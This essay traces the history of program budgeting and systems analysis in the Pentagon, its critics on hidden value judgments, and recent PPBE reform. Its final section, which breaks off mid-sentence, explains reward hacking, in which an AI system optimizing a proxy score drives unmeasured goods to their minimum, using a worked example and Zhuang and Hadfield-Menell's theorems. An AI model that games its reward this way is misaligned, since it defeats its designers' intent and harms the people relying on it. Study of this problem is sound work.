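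A weapon with two uses can be worth buying even if it costs more than the alternative under each heading. If the wing could drop only 7,000 tons, missiles could do one of its jobs for less money, and fighter-bombers could do the other. But replacing the wing would take $70 million of missiles and another $70 million of fighter-bombers, which is $40 million more than the wing costs. The wing is therefore the better buy, provided the country never needs it for both jobs at once. An analyst who looks at only one heading will miss this saving, because the wing's other job is treated as a spillover.

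The analyst can run the comparison under both headings, but then someone has to judge how likely each war is. In *Organizational Structures and Planning*, James Schlesinger (1967) allowed that the real B-52's new role in Vietnam might be a lucky find, but thought that cost-effectiveness calculations cast some doubt on that. Schlesinger was then an economist at RAND and became Secretary of Defense in 1973.

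### Johnson's order

Johnson announced on 25 August 1965 that he wanted the new system throughout the federal government. In October the Bureau of the Budget, which prepared the President's budget, told more than twenty agencies to submit a plan covering several years, memoranda comparing ways to meet their objectives, and special studies of particular problems.

The best-known results came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where William Gorham, a veteran of RAND and the Pentagon, led the work. His analysts compared ways to prevent deaths and disease. Robert Grosse, an official who worked on the studies, later published figures that include these:

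| Program | Cost per death averted | Savings per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading people to wear seat belts | $87 | more than $1,300 |
| Detecting cervical cancer | about $3,500 | about $9 |
| Treating arthritis | no deaths averted | about $42 |

The savings were avoided medical bills and lost earnings. Seat belts rank first on both measures, so the choice of criterion doesn't affect their place. But cervical cancer ranks ahead of arthritis if the aim is to prevent deaths, and far behind it if the aim is to save money. Counting earnings also makes a worker's health worth more than a retired person's. The analysts could not settle which measure was right. Their comparison was still useful because it showed how cheap seat belts were, and the old budget would hardly have prompted anyone to compare them with cancer screening.

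Few agencies had analysts of this quality. Most produced the documents but prepared their ordinary budgets much as before. Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Andrew Rouse studied sixteen agencies in 1969 and found that the system had changed few major decisions. On 21 June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget, the bureau's successor, told agencies that they no longer had to submit the plans, memoranda and studies. Allen Schick argued in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973) that the system failed because it never became part of routine budgeting and because the government had hastily introduced it everywhere at once.

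The Pentagon kept PPBS. It had a decade of RAND's work to draw on, and a Secretary with authority over the whole department's budget had wanted the system. From 1969, Melvin Laird gave each service a spending limit and let it propose its own programs before the Systems Analysis Office reviewed them. The services regained some initiative, but the program categories and the five-year plan remained.

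### Wildavsky's case for bargaining

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, had expected trouble. He argued in *The Political Economy of Efficiency* (1966), much as McKean had, that efficiency depends on the objective, so people must agree on one before analysts start. An analyst can compare buses with trains for a city that wants to move more commuters, but if some residents want faster journeys and others want to keep strangers out of their neighborhood, the analyst has to decide whose aim counts.

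Wildavsky had gone further in a 1961 article on budget reform, arguing that a rule for what the budget should contain would amount to a complete theory of what the government ought to do. Such a theory is close to the social utility function that RAND's economists lacked and for which they had substituted partial tests. Wildavsky preferred to let politics decide what the budget should contain.

He also thought that program budgeting moved power to the center. Only an official above the bureaus can define the programs, state their objectives and compare them across bureaus. In the Pentagon, this shift was partly intended. McNamara's formal powers came from a 1958 law, as Schlesinger points out, but the program budget gave him the information he needed to use them.

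Wildavsky argued that people who bargain show how much they value different things by what they fight for and what they give up, while an analyst has to assume these values. Congress can trade a dam against a school without anyone writing down the value of either. Bargaining also gives those who would lose from a program a chance to object before the government starts it.

But a bargain reveals what people value only if they have to give something up to get what they ask for. Before 1961 the services, like Enthoven and Rowen's college student, did not have to, so a long list of requests was weak evidence of what they valued most. In the carrier dispute, the Navy stated a rate of exchange between nuclear and oil-burning task groups because McNamara demanded an equal-cost comparison. Ordinary bargaining had not produced one. Bargaining also reflects only the preferences of people with enough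 power to take part.

In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), Wildavsky proposed dropping PPBS but keeping the analysts. He thought that producing documents for every program wasted effort that would be better used on a few good studies. The health studies support him, since finding that seat belts were a cheap way to save lives did not require a multi-year plan for a whole department.

### Schlesinger on planning too far ahead

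Schlesinger liked grouping spending by purpose, which he called "an improved way" of structuring budgets, but he distrusted the five-year plan. He distinguished two kinds of planning. In "Cook's tour" planning, named after the package tour, the planner fixes the route and timetable years ahead. The other kind is named after Lewis and Clark, who crossed the American West from 1804 to 1806. They knew that they would come to forks in the river but not where, so they had to prepare to choose when they got there.

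A fixed plan suits a problem with one main uncertainty. Highway planners do not know how much traffic will grow, but they can build an overpass wide enough for extra lanes. Defense planners may be wrong about the enemy, the kind of war, the technology and their own government's aims all at once, and they cannot make a similar allowance for all of these. Schlesinger wanted them to use research to develop options cheaply, without committing to buy the results, and to delay production decisions until manufacturing lead times required them.

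Schlesinger had some embarrassing examples. In January 1964 McNamara said that the Air Force would soon retire its B-57 bombers. Instead it sent them to Vietnam, where for a time they were the principal tactical bomber. Between 1961 and 1963 the Pentagon argued bitterly over how many Minuteman missiles it would have five or more years later, and McNamara's office cut numbers that it had tentatively approved. Schlesinger thought nobody had needed to settle the matter so early. A less determined Secretary might have kept the higher numbers rather than reopen the dispute.

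Analysts who compare weapons by lifetime cost assume that the government will keep each one for its entire life, which makes it harder to treat cancellation as a normal outcome. They can avoid this by also estimating the cost up to each point at which the program could stop. Schlesinger thought that establishing such points would be worth extra spending.

Schlesinger's strongest criticism concerned general-purpose forces. McNamara's analysts looked for the best mix of, say, aircraft and infantry divisions for a major war in Europe. They assumed that the best mix was sharply defined and that forces chosen this way would do nearly as well in any smaller war. Schlesinger saw little reason to hold both assumptions together, because if the mix matters a great deal in one war, it should matter at least as much across different wars. In Vietnam, for example, the Air Force was flying expensive aircraft,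 designed largely to deliver nuclear weapons, on repeated missions against heavy ground fire.

The heading "general-purpose" obscured this choice of criterion. Analysts could compare everything under it by performance in a European war without having to defend giving other wars almost no weight. One excuse for the assumption is that forces that deter the war they were built for will tend to fight somewhere else.

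According to Schlesinger, McNamara's office and the Air Force also divided power awkwardly. The office decided that the United States should keep wars non-nuclear if possible, but it left the Air Force to propose the aircraft, and the Air Force kept proposing small numbers of costly ones. The office did not insist on a different force or provide enough money for one, and then complained that the services were uncooperative. Schlesinger wrote that it filled "the roles of both judge and plaintiff," since it also set the rules of debate, argued for its own strategy and ruled on the result.

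This complicates Wildavsky's objection, because the center had gained the power to reject proposals but did not use it to get the forces its strategy required. Schlesinger suggested delegating more work to small groups and assigning one official to argue against prevailing ideas. But he expected any such office to drift into serving short-term aims, and that is a fair objection to his proposal.

Schlesinger still thought McNamara's Pentagon was a great improvement. It had made at least as many errors as its predecessors, but the average error cost less because McNamara canceled large, doubtful projects. Schlesinger considered this a sensible way to proceed under uncertainty.

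### The Senate inquiry and the defenders' reply

In 1967, Senator Henry Jackson of Washington began hearings on PPBS in a subcommittee on national security. He wanted to know how well it had worked in defense and whether it suited foreign policy. Enthoven told the senators that analysis was an aid to judgment, and that its advantage was stating assumptions openly so that others could check them. Charles Schultze, the budget director, also said the system was meant to help political decisions, not replace them. Schlesinger sent a memorandum warning about subjective measures, among other things.

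In a memorandum on foreign affairs, the economist Thomas Schelling noted that McNamara controlled one department's budget, but several agencies spent money in the same foreign country and nobody had comparable control over them all. Grouping the agencies' spending by purpose would not give any official the power to move money between them. Much of foreign policy also consists of decisions that hardly appear in a budget, such as whether to recognize a government.

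The defenders could fairly reply to most of these critics that the old budget also made choices about what mattered, but nobody had to state or defend them. In the late 1950s each service's share of defense spending barely changed from year to year, which was itself a decision about priorities. The Navy paid for Polaris submarines out of its share, so they competed with destroyers for money, even though they did the same job as Minuteman missiles.

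Enthoven and Rowen describe how an unexamined criterion affected military forces in the 1950s. The administration favored weapons for all-out nuclear war and cut the forces meant for limited wars. To protect themselves, those forces tried to show that they could deliver atomic weapons too. The criterion thus changed their stated purpose, though no one had compared it with an alternative.

But the same passage gives some support to Wildavsky. Enthoven and Rowen thought that conventional forces might have fared even worse without officers who had a stake in them. Because policy follows fashion, they preferred to discard a seemingly obsolete mission too slowly rather than too quickly. A central analyst who believed in the nuclear fashion could have finished running down conventional forces sooner. In the preface, however, they wrote that they had since come to think the paper understated the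 harm that rivalry did.

Schultze answered the case for bargaining more directly in *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending* (1968). He accepted that budgets would remain political and wanted analysts to take part as advocates of efficiency, alongside the advocates of particular programs. That seems the most defensible version of PPBS, because it makes the analyst's criterion one more position that others can challenge. But that role is hard to maintain when the analysts work for the official who decides.

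### Reform since 2024

The Pentagon still uses a descendant of the 1961 system, now called PPBE, with an E for "execution". In the defense policy act for fiscal 2022, Congress set up a commission to review it. The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) drew on more than 400 interviews and recommended replacing PPBE with a new system, the Defense Resourcing System.

Much of the report is about the speed of spending, but the commissioners also found that budgets were hard to link to strategy. The services typically prepared their programs before the department had finished its guidance, which was often late and written by consensus. The commission wanted senior leaders to discuss war games and cost comparisons starting in November and to issue guidance the following February. The services would then submit a single proposal instead of separate program and budget documents.

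It also wanted to regroup the budget. The table compares its proposal with the accounts that Congress receives and the programs of 1961.

| Budget | Top level | Below that |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts Congress receives | Type of spending, such as research or procurement | Service, then account and program |
| PPBS programs of 1961 | Mostly purpose, such as strategic retaliation | Elements from any service |
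| Commission's proposal | Service or defense agency | Capability area, then program, then type of spending |

The new structure would let a member of Congress see the research, purchase and operating costs of a weapon together. It would do less than the 1961 programs to make the services compete, because a Navy missile and an Air Force missile with the same job would be budgeted under different services. The commission expected comparisons of similar areas across services to become easier, but someone would still have to make them.

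"Tactical aviation", one of the commission's examples of a capability area, also describes equipment more than an objective. The commission repeated a founding principle of PPBS, that decisions should rest on "explicit criteria of national interest". Regrouping the accounts does not supply those criteria, and budget officials would still have to decide which heading to use for a bomber with two missions.

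The commission made 28 recommendations, which the Congressional Research Service's *PPBE Reform Commission Final Report Recommendations* lists in a table. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* directed the Secretary of Defense to form a team to oversee their implementation. The Department of Defense's *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* described 26 initiatives with goals for 2028. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOD Issues PPBE Reform Implementation Report*, one of the plan's four objectives was to strengthen and simplify the path from strategy to budget to capability.

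By July 2025 the Department of Defense was asking Congress mainly for freedom to move money. Its *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (2025) proposed keeping about 5 per cent of operating funds available for a second year and raising the limits on transfers that need no prior approval, for example from $15 million to $40 million in procurement. The department planned to merge some budget lines, but did not list regrouping the whole budget by capability among its proposals. These changes would help a manager respond to a surprise, as Schlesinger wanted, but would not show which objective the money served.

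The defense policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, went further in changing how the Pentagon buys weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* calls it a historic reform of budgeting and acquisition, and describes new executives who will manage related programs as a portfolio. These executives could weigh programs against each other, but only within their own portfolios. According to the committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*, its earlier bill would have ordered a study of a joint board to set priorities among capabilities and improve program budgeting.

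The appropriators were less willing to change the budget. Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026) reported that in January 2026 they approved all 13 mergers of budget lines that the Army had requested but refused its request for higher transfer limits. They called changes to the structure of appropriations "premature" until the department made full use of its existing powers, and complained that it had offered no new quantitative analysis to justify them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* describes them as supporting faster purchases but doubting the need for more budget flexibility.

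They had a point about existing powers. The Congressional Research Service had earlier reported the argument that the department could change all or part of the process without Congress. The Pentagon needs no law to finish its guidance before the services write their programs. But appropriators also have an interest in the present accounts, which let them control spending in detail, and their wish to keep those accounts would not have surprised Wildavsky.

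The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has not announced a replacement on its undated page *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform*, which mentions only modernizing and changing the process. Even the five-year plan seemed uncertain in early 2026, when Defense Daily's *Official* (2026) reported that the acting comptroller, Jay Hurst, would not commit to including a five-year projection in the fiscal 2027 request.

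When Hurst presented that request, for $1.5 trillion, he broke the money down by service and added a category of "presidential priorities". According to the transcript, *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*, this category included the Golden Dome missile defense system, drones, AI and data infrastructure, and the defense industrial base. Hitch's staff would have grouped missile defense with other defenses against attack and asked which gave the most protection for the money. The new category groups it with drones and the defense industrial base because they are all priorities of the President.

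## The charge that value choices passed as technical results

Critics of McNamara's Pentagon complained that its analysts ranked weapons according to someone's priorities but presented the ranking as a technical result. The complaint combines three claims: that criteria contain value judgments, that analysts hid those judgments, and that the wrong people made them. Any of these can be true without the others, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

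### What the economists conceded

The RAND economists never disputed that criteria contain value judgments. They wrote in 1951 that choosing objectives inescapably required judgment. In 1956 Hitch argued that the choice of criteria distinguishes operations research from other sciences, because its practitioners recommend policies as well as trying to understand and predict. He said plainly that this choice involves values. Schlesinger wrote in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967) that nobody had yet devised adequate measures of merit for most higher-level problems. He expected "the irreducibly subjective element" in these measures to remain substantial even if they improved.

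These admissions appeared in papers for other specialists. Schlesinger put his in a footnote, after saying that he could not discuss the criterion problem at length. Hitch suspected that his colleagues avoided the subject because they thought philosophizing about values was "not science" and therefore "not quite respectable." As a result, he wrote, their journals carried articles on mathematical technique, along with case studies whose authors reported their criteria as casually as they had chosen them.

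One of the method's founders had already made a version of the charge that analysts hid their values. He thought they did it out of embarrassment and lack of interest. Some later critics suspected more sinister motives, but the effect on readers of those case studies would have been the same.

### Nuclear strategy as calculation

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and game theorist at the University of Michigan, attacked the strategists on technical grounds in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). To calculate a best strategy, a game theorist needs a number for how much each side values each outcome, and usually another for how likely each outcome is. Rapoport argued that strategists had no experience from which to estimate the chance of a nuclear war, so their numbers were based on their own opinions and values, and the mathematics made those opinions look more precise than they were.

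Rapoport also thought that better calculation could make things worse. Each of two rival countries may be better off arming, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had armed. A strategist who calculates only his own country's best move will keep recommending more weapons. He contrasted this strategist, who asks how to gain an advantage over an opponent, with a critic who also asks what sort of person he will become if he gains it.

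The political scientist Philip Green made a related argument in *Deadly Logic*, a 1966 book on the theory of deterrence. He argued that Herman Kahn, Albert Wohlstetter and other theorists claimed scientific authority for work that rested on political and moral assumptions. They assumed that the Soviet Union was hostile and that nuclear deterrence was necessary, so they compared ways of deterring it and seldom included disarmament among the alternatives. Green thought this was bad for democracy as well as for scholarship, because citizens would defer to experts on questions where the experts had no special authority.

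Assured destruction gives both men a good example, since McNamara's percentages for Soviet deaths read like an engineering specification, though he did not hide from Congress that they were a judgment. The damage curve that Enthoven and Smith offered in support of them did pass for a technical result, but it reflects where Russians live, not what would deter their leaders.

Rapoport was right that doing calculations with a value judgment does not make the judgment more morally justified, but his objection to the numbers establishes less than he wanted. A government that refuses to put a figure on deterrence still has to decide how many missiles to buy, and without a stated figure that decision will depend on which general argues most persuasively.

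Green's point about missing alternatives is harder to answer. Wohlstetter's team compared four ways of basing bombers, but the comparison could not show whether bombing Soviet industry was a good idea, as the team more or less said. Schlesinger (1967) defended such omissions in *On Relating Non-Technical Elements to System Studies*. He thought any major system study inevitably contains some implicit nontechnical assumptions, and an analyst may reasonably leave out political and social factors to make progress on one critical part of a problem. He thought the main trouble came later, when officials moved from the study to a decision. This division of labor is fair, but it depends on officials noticing what the analyst left out, which is hard to do.

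### Borrowed authority

Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley's Space Sciences Laboratory, saw the method applied outside the Pentagon. In 1964 California's governor, Edmund Brown, launched a program that hired aerospace companies to study crime, waste, transportation and the handling of information. The state later added welfare. Brown hoped to improve government, but he also expected cuts in defense work and wanted to find other work for the companies.

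Hoos (1967), in *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems*, reported that the companies that won the work filled much of their proposals with lists of their NASA and Air Force contracts. An engineer whose knowledge of population came at best from an undergraduate minor might become the team's "demography specialist". The state gave one company six months to work out how to cope with crime. Hoos wrote that the programmers' old joke "garbage in, garbage out" had become "Garbage In, Gospel Out", and that officials who did not follow the mathematics were reluctant to say so.

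In *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems*, Hoos (1968) argued that an analyst comparing costs with benefits must decide whose costs and whose benefits to count, and that accounting cannot settle this choice. She used welfare as an example. One analyst might define the welfare system to include the failings of schools, hospitals and the job market, while another might define it around the inadequacies of the people who receive welfare. Each takes a political position before calculating anything, and the two will collect different data and recommend different policies.

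Hoos watched the California program firsthand, and her account is believable. But her 1968 paper describes the studies only in general terms, so it is hard to tell how often a definition like this changed a recommendation. The companies were also selling to a client that had poor data and little experience of analysis. Schlesinger thought McNamara's staff had succeeded partly because others had spent years developing the data on defense. Still, the Pentagon's reputation helped to sell the California studies, and Hoos argued that it had also protected the method from criticism that a less distinguished one would have received.

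Hoos (1972) went further in *Futurology and the future of systems analysis*, concluding that the techniques were not "appropriate to deal with problems which are essentially human and social." This seems too strong. The federal health analysts who found that seat belts were a very cheap way to prevent deaths were dealing with a human problem, and hardly anyone objects to preventing deaths cheaply.

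### Tribe's three biases

Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, made this criticism most systematically in a 1972 article, "Policy Science: Analysis or Ideology?" He argued that the techniques themselves favor some values over others, even when analysts use them honestly.

One of these biases is toward whatever people can measure. Schlesinger had explained five years earlier that an analyst can reduce most costs to money, but that objectives are often numerous, have no common unit, and need arbitrary judgments before anyone can price them. A comparison of costs and benefits therefore tends to become "primarily a crude cost comparison," which favors the cheapest option even if nobody prefers cheap weapons. The officers who complained that McNamara's staff undervalued a bomber's flexibility were describing the same bias, although Schlesinger thought extravagance in pursuit of badly defined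 objectives might be a bigger problem overall.

Tribe's next complaint was that analysts value a process only for its results. Suppose a town gets the same dam whether its residents agree to it or an agency imposes it. An analyst who scores the dam will score both cases the same, but many people would say that the residents were wronged if the agency imposed it. This complaint goes beyond Wildavsky's defense of bargaining, which rested largely on what bargaining achieves. When McNamara ordered the oil-burning carrier just before the hearings on it, the committee's chairman had reason to be annoyed even if oil was the right choice, and comparing task groups could not have accounted for that.

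Finally, Tribe argued that analysts take people's preferences as given, even though a policy may change them. If a country builds fallout shelters for everyone, its people may come to think of nuclear war as something to prepare for, like floods. An analyst who asks only how well the shelters serve today's preferences will not consider whether that change is welcome.

This criticism fits textbooks of optimization better than it fits RAND's best work. According to Hoos, Hitch regarded learning about objectives as the purpose of a systems study, and said RAND had never begun a major one with satisfactory objectives. Wohlstetter's team started by studying the cost of building bases and ended up studying whether the bombers would survive. But people at RAND were mostly discovering what their client already wanted on reflection. They did not ask the questions Tribe had in mind, which were whether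 the client ought to want it and whether a new weapon would change what he wanted.

Some analysts came to accept much of this. Henry Rowen, who had worked on the bomber bases with Wohlstetter, contributed to *When Values Conflict* (Tribe, Schelling and Voss, 1976), a collection of essays on environmental decisions. He wrote that objectives, criteria and qualitative factors "are not just matters of analytic technique" because they are tied to how people form preferences.

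### The case for explicit analysis

Enthoven and Smith answered the charge of hidden values in *How Much Is Enough?* by making open and explicit analysis one of the basic principles of McNamara's system. They argued that everyone with an interest in a decision should receive the data, assumptions and calculations and be able to retrace the steps to the conclusion. A reader who dislikes the criterion can then substitute another and see what changes.

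Quantitative analysis can expose a value judgment that a verbal argument would have left unexamined. In *Pitfalls of Analysis*, a 1980 book he edited with Quade, Giandomenico Majone recalls a weapons study in which somebody had set an arbitrary limit on casualties. Whoever set the limit probably thought of it as a refusal to put a price on life. But to stay within it, the analysts' preferred designs spent $100 million at the margin to save one life. An analyst finds such a price by relaxing the limit slightly. If allowing one more death cuts the cost by $100 million, the limit implicitly values a life at that amount. Majone thought the same money could probably have saved many more lives elsewhere, so the limit was a mistake even for someone who cared only about saving lives.

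Within the government, explicit analysis sometimes worked as Enthoven and Smith said it should. The budget director used McNamara's own figures to question his request for Minuteman missiles. The Army could dispute the Vietnam studies point by point because the Systems Analysis Office circulated its data and reasoning.

Schlesinger thought that putting numbers into an argument moved it from ideology to calculation. Rapoport and Tribe would have answered that this worried them because the ideology might remain in the choice of what to count. Each side is right about some cases. Calculating the price of the casualty limit made the limit easier to criticize. But the flattening damage curve looked like a reason to stop at the chosen level of assured destruction, which made that level harder to challenge.

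Analysts also cannot disclose assumptions they do not know they have made. In *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), Quade's chapter on pitfalls gives an example. RAND analysts compared thousands of possible bomber designs by simulating bombing campaigns on a computer, and found that the number of engines strongly affected survival. When they asked the designers what it would cost to add engines, the designers replied that they had calculated each aircraft's total thrust but had never specified how many engines would supply it. The people who prepared the loss data had counted the engines in a set of drawings. The artist had added them because the diagrams did not look like airplanes without them, and had chosen whatever number seemed to suit the wing.

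That assumption was about hardware, and somebody eventually caught it. A mistaken assumption about values is less likely to produce a surprising result that makes people check it. Schlesinger thought the most damaging biases came from honest conviction, and that hiring more honest or more intelligent analysts would not remove them.

### Analysis as argument

Quade had warned in 1968 against mistaking systems analysis for a "coldly objective" scientific method. He wrote that people use judgment to decide which alternatives to consider, which factors are relevant, which numbers to use and what the results mean. Majone developed this into a general account of analysis, comparing the analyst to a craftsman who makes arguments out of data, assumptions and technical tools. Such an argument can't be proved like a theorem and is at best adequate, given the problem, the quality of the data, the available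 tools and the client's needs. He used "pitfall" to mean a plausible error of reasoning that can ruin the whole argument, unlike a wrong figure that only changes the answer somewhat.

Majone's best case is a study of pollution in the Delaware River. The study's engineers measured water quality by dissolved oxygen, as sanitary engineers traditionally did. This directed attention to the industrial stretch between Philadelphia and Wilmington, where oxygen was lowest. But according to Majone, there was no reason to believe that raising the oxygen there to any affordable level would make the river better for recreation or other uses. The economists accepted the engineers' measure without questioning it, and the agency in charge ended up choosing among oxygen levels. Analysts are often told not to accept a client's statement of the problem uncritically. Majone thought it was just as serious a mistake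 to accept the experts' statement uncritically.

The engineers had no political motive, as far as Majone's account shows, and they concealed nothing. They made a policy decision by following a professional habit, and it was hard to notice because it looked like a choice of instrument. This is probably the most common way a value judgment passes for a technical one. RAND did something similar in 1950 when it compared bombers by the damage done in a single raid.

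If an analysis is an argument, its criterion is a premise, and an opponent who rejects that premise is entitled to reject the conclusion. This view concedes much to the critics, but it also gives analysts a more modest standard that they can meet. Majone and Quade cautioned that avoiding pitfalls guarantees only minimal quality. Two competent analysts can avoid every pitfall and still disagree because they value different things.

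### Who was able to check

Few people outside the Pentagon had the access, skill and time to retrace an analyst's steps. The 1950 bomber study stayed classified for decades, and Wohlstetter's many briefings on the base study were not for the public. Quade wrote that even the client cannot repeat a study, seldom has time to review it closely, and must take much of it on faith. "Trust requires disclosure," he added, meaning that the analyst must tell the client how he handled the subjective parts. The book's preface quotes Henry Kissinger on the widening gap between the sophistication of technical studies and the capacity of overworked leaders to absorb them.

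Congress was worse off than the Secretary. Schlesinger wrote in 1967 that outsiders, and even Congress, had only a nominal influence on how the Defense Department divided its money. In Banfield (2023), in *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness*, there is a list of the bodies that gave Congress analysts of its own:

- the Congressional Research Service, in its modern form, in 1970
- the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972
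- the General Accounting Office's division for program evaluation in 1974
- the Congressional Budget Office in 1974

McNamara left the Pentagon in February 1968, so Congress had none of these while he was there. In the carrier dispute, the Joint Committee could challenge him effectively because Rickover and the Navy had their own figures. A committee had much less evidence for challenging a decision on which McNamara and the services agreed.

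Hoos complained in 1968 that copies of most finished systems studies of social problems were unavailable, even though the studies had nothing to do with weapons. An agency that had spent a large sum on a study did not want to hear that it was poor, so it handed the study to a friendly task force that could be trusted to "bury it decently." Schlesinger thought that officials inside the government asked searching questions about data mainly when they disliked the conclusion. He added that the agencies with the most doubtful premises were sometimes the most skillful with the new quantitative tools.

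But a critic does not need a security clearance to dispute a criterion. Rapoport and Green knew that McNamara's strategists measured deterrence by destruction, and they could criticize that choice. They could not calculate how many missiles the country would need under a different criterion, so they could not show that the choice had made a practical difference. The value judgment behind assured destruction was thus fairly open, even though outsiders could not check the calculation. In the Delaware study, anyone could check the oxygen figures, but the choice of oxygen went unexamined.

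Publishing a criterion also has a drawback, because people can design things to satisfy it. As comptroller, Hitch warned in 1964 against contracts that would reward a weapon's manufacturer by an analytical formula. He compared them to the handicap rules in yacht racing, which try to let very different boats compete fairly. Serious competitors study the formula and build odd boats whose only appeal is that the rule underrates their speed. The rule committee then closes the loophole, and presumably somebody finds another. This is a good argument against paying contractors by a fixed formula, but a poor one for keeping the criterion from Congress, because Congress does not build the weapons.

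Many studies did present value choices as technical results, though usually without intent to deceive. In the clearest case of deliberate hiding, a military headquarters changed who counted as an enemy soldier in the Vietnam strength figures, and McNamara's analysts had no part in it.

### Who should choose the criterion

Hitch accused analysts who let the customer choose the criterion of "authorititis." He argued that a self-respecting scientist would not let a customer define a scientific problem, so an analyst should not either. McKean similarly argued that economists often describe the consequences of several policies and leave voters to choose according to their own values, but an operations researcher is trying to identify the best policy, so describing consequences is not enough. The customer can help by describing his general objectives, but someone still has to turn an objective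 such as "protect the convoys" into something countable.

Hitch's comparison with science is only half right. A customer who wants the screen that lets the fewest submarines through has reasoned badly, because keeping the ships in port would meet that criterion best, and the analyst should tell him so. A customer who prefers more cargo in three months to even more cargo in eleven has not made an error, since he may know the date of the invasion. On questions like that, the customer has as much authority as a scientist has on questions of fact.

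One compromise is for the analyst to remove the clearly inferior options and let the official choose among the rest. Even that is not neutral, as an invented example shows. Four bombing plans cost the same:

| Plan | Targets destroyed | Crews lost | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 900,000 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 700,000 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 100,000 |
| D | 50 | 20 | 400,000 |

An analyst who records only targets and crews will drop plan C, because plan B destroys more targets and loses fewer crews. The official then chooses among plans A, B and D, believing he is making the value judgment himself, though he can weigh only the measures he sees. If the analyst also records civilian deaths, plan C is the best of the four on that measure and has to stay on the list. Whether a measure counts for or against a plan is also a choice. Under assured destruction, civilian deaths would have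 counted in plan A's favor.

The argument for leaving the criterion to an accountable official is still strong. Voters can replace a President, a President can dismiss a Secretary of Defense, and Congress can refuse funding. Nobody had given Paxson's team the authority to decide that bombers were meant for a single raid, and the list of Soviet targets behind the base study had no official status. Early advocates of government analysis seem to have had the same arrangement in mind. Radin recalls in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* the assumption that analysis units would sit at the top of an organization and serve its senior executives, who would define the values and the agenda.

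By this standard McNamara was the right person to set the level of assured destruction, and the officers who thought civilian analysts had usurped their role had a weaker case than they believed. An officer knows more than a Secretary of Defense about how carriers fight, but that knowledge does not settle how much the country should spend on them. The charge that the wrong people made the value choices is much stronger against RAND in 1950 than against the Pentagon in 1964.

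However, officials can be accountable in name only. The agency on the Delaware was legally responsible for its decision, but the engineers had already reduced it to a choice of oxygen levels. Quade worried that busy administrators would let an analyst or a model do part of their job. He also described the opposite problem, which he called the party line, where people working on a study learn that senior officers dislike certain assumptions or alternatives and stress them less and less until they forget them. The official can still make the choice, but only among options his staff thought he would like.

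Rowen's remedy was to rely less on any one analyst and more on "a competitive analytic process." A story in Quade's chapter supports this remedy. In 1937 some British officials wanted to stop research on infrared detection because an enemy could easily counter it. R. V. Jones, a physicist working on infrared, responded by thinking of a way to defeat radar by dropping what the British called "window" and Americans call chaff. Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer, could not quite bring himself to urge trials of something so likely to spoil his own invention, and others carried them out much later.

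Competition between agencies works best on questions they disagree on. The Navy gave Congress a rival estimate of what reactors were worth because it wanted reactors. But Schlesinger warned that biases often reinforce each other instead of clashing. Although the Air Force, the Navy and McNamara's staff argued over which nuclear weapons to buy, they all assumed that the country should threaten the Soviet Union with them, so none had a reason to pay for a study of the alternatives that Green found missing.

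## What happens when an AI system optimizes a stand-in for its objective

A RAND analyst chose a criterion, compared a list of options and gave the client a recommendation. The designer of an AI system also chooses a criterion, usually a numerical score called a reward, but then has a computer search for the behavior that scores best. In reinforcement learning, for example, the system tries many actions and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Like McKean's proximate indicators, the score only stands in for what the designer wants, so researchers call it a proxy reward. They use the term reward hacking when a system scores well without doing what its designers meant the score to measure.

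### Ten units and two goods

Suppose a system divides 10 units of a resource between two goods, putting *x* units into the first and *y* into the second. The true value of the result is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit put into a good adds less value than the last. The designer can count *x* but not *y*, and tells the system to make *x* as large as possible.

| *x* (the criterion) | *y* | True value |
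|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 (the best possible) |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the system starts with *x* = 2 and *y* = 8, moving the first three units from *y* to *x* raises both the criterion and the true value. After that, the criterion keeps rising while the true value falls, because the system gives up scarce *y* for plentiful *x*. At *x* = 9, gaining *x* adds value at a rate of about 0.17 per unit, while losing *y* reduces it at a rate of 0.5 per unit. The true value ends at 3.16, lower than where it started. A designer who had watched only the first three units move would have concluded that *x* was a good criterion.

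The designer might notice that *y* has fallen to zero and require at least 2 units of it. The system then stops at 8 and 2, and the true value is 4.24, which recovers more than four-fifths of the loss. But the system provides no more *y* than the minimum, so the result depends on how well the designer sets that minimum. The best minimum is 5, but to know that, the designer would already have to know the best division.

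Hitch warned against criteria that repeatedly need this kind of patch. Suppose a third good, *z*, also adds √*z* to the true value, but nobody has noticed it. The system, still required to keep 2 units of *y*, chooses 8 units of *x*, 2 of *y* and none of *z*. This is again worth 4.24, but an even split among the three goods would be worth 5.48.

### The theorem of 2020

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper from the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on fewer than *L* of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. The robot then raises the proxy as far as it can.

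Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, as *y* did. That level may be tolerable. In the two-good example, *y* can't fall below zero, so the true value never drops below 3.16.

The second theorem says when the harm has no such limit. Pick any level of true utility, however low. The robot will eventually push utility down to that level or lower, whichever attributes the proxy includes, if two conditions hold:

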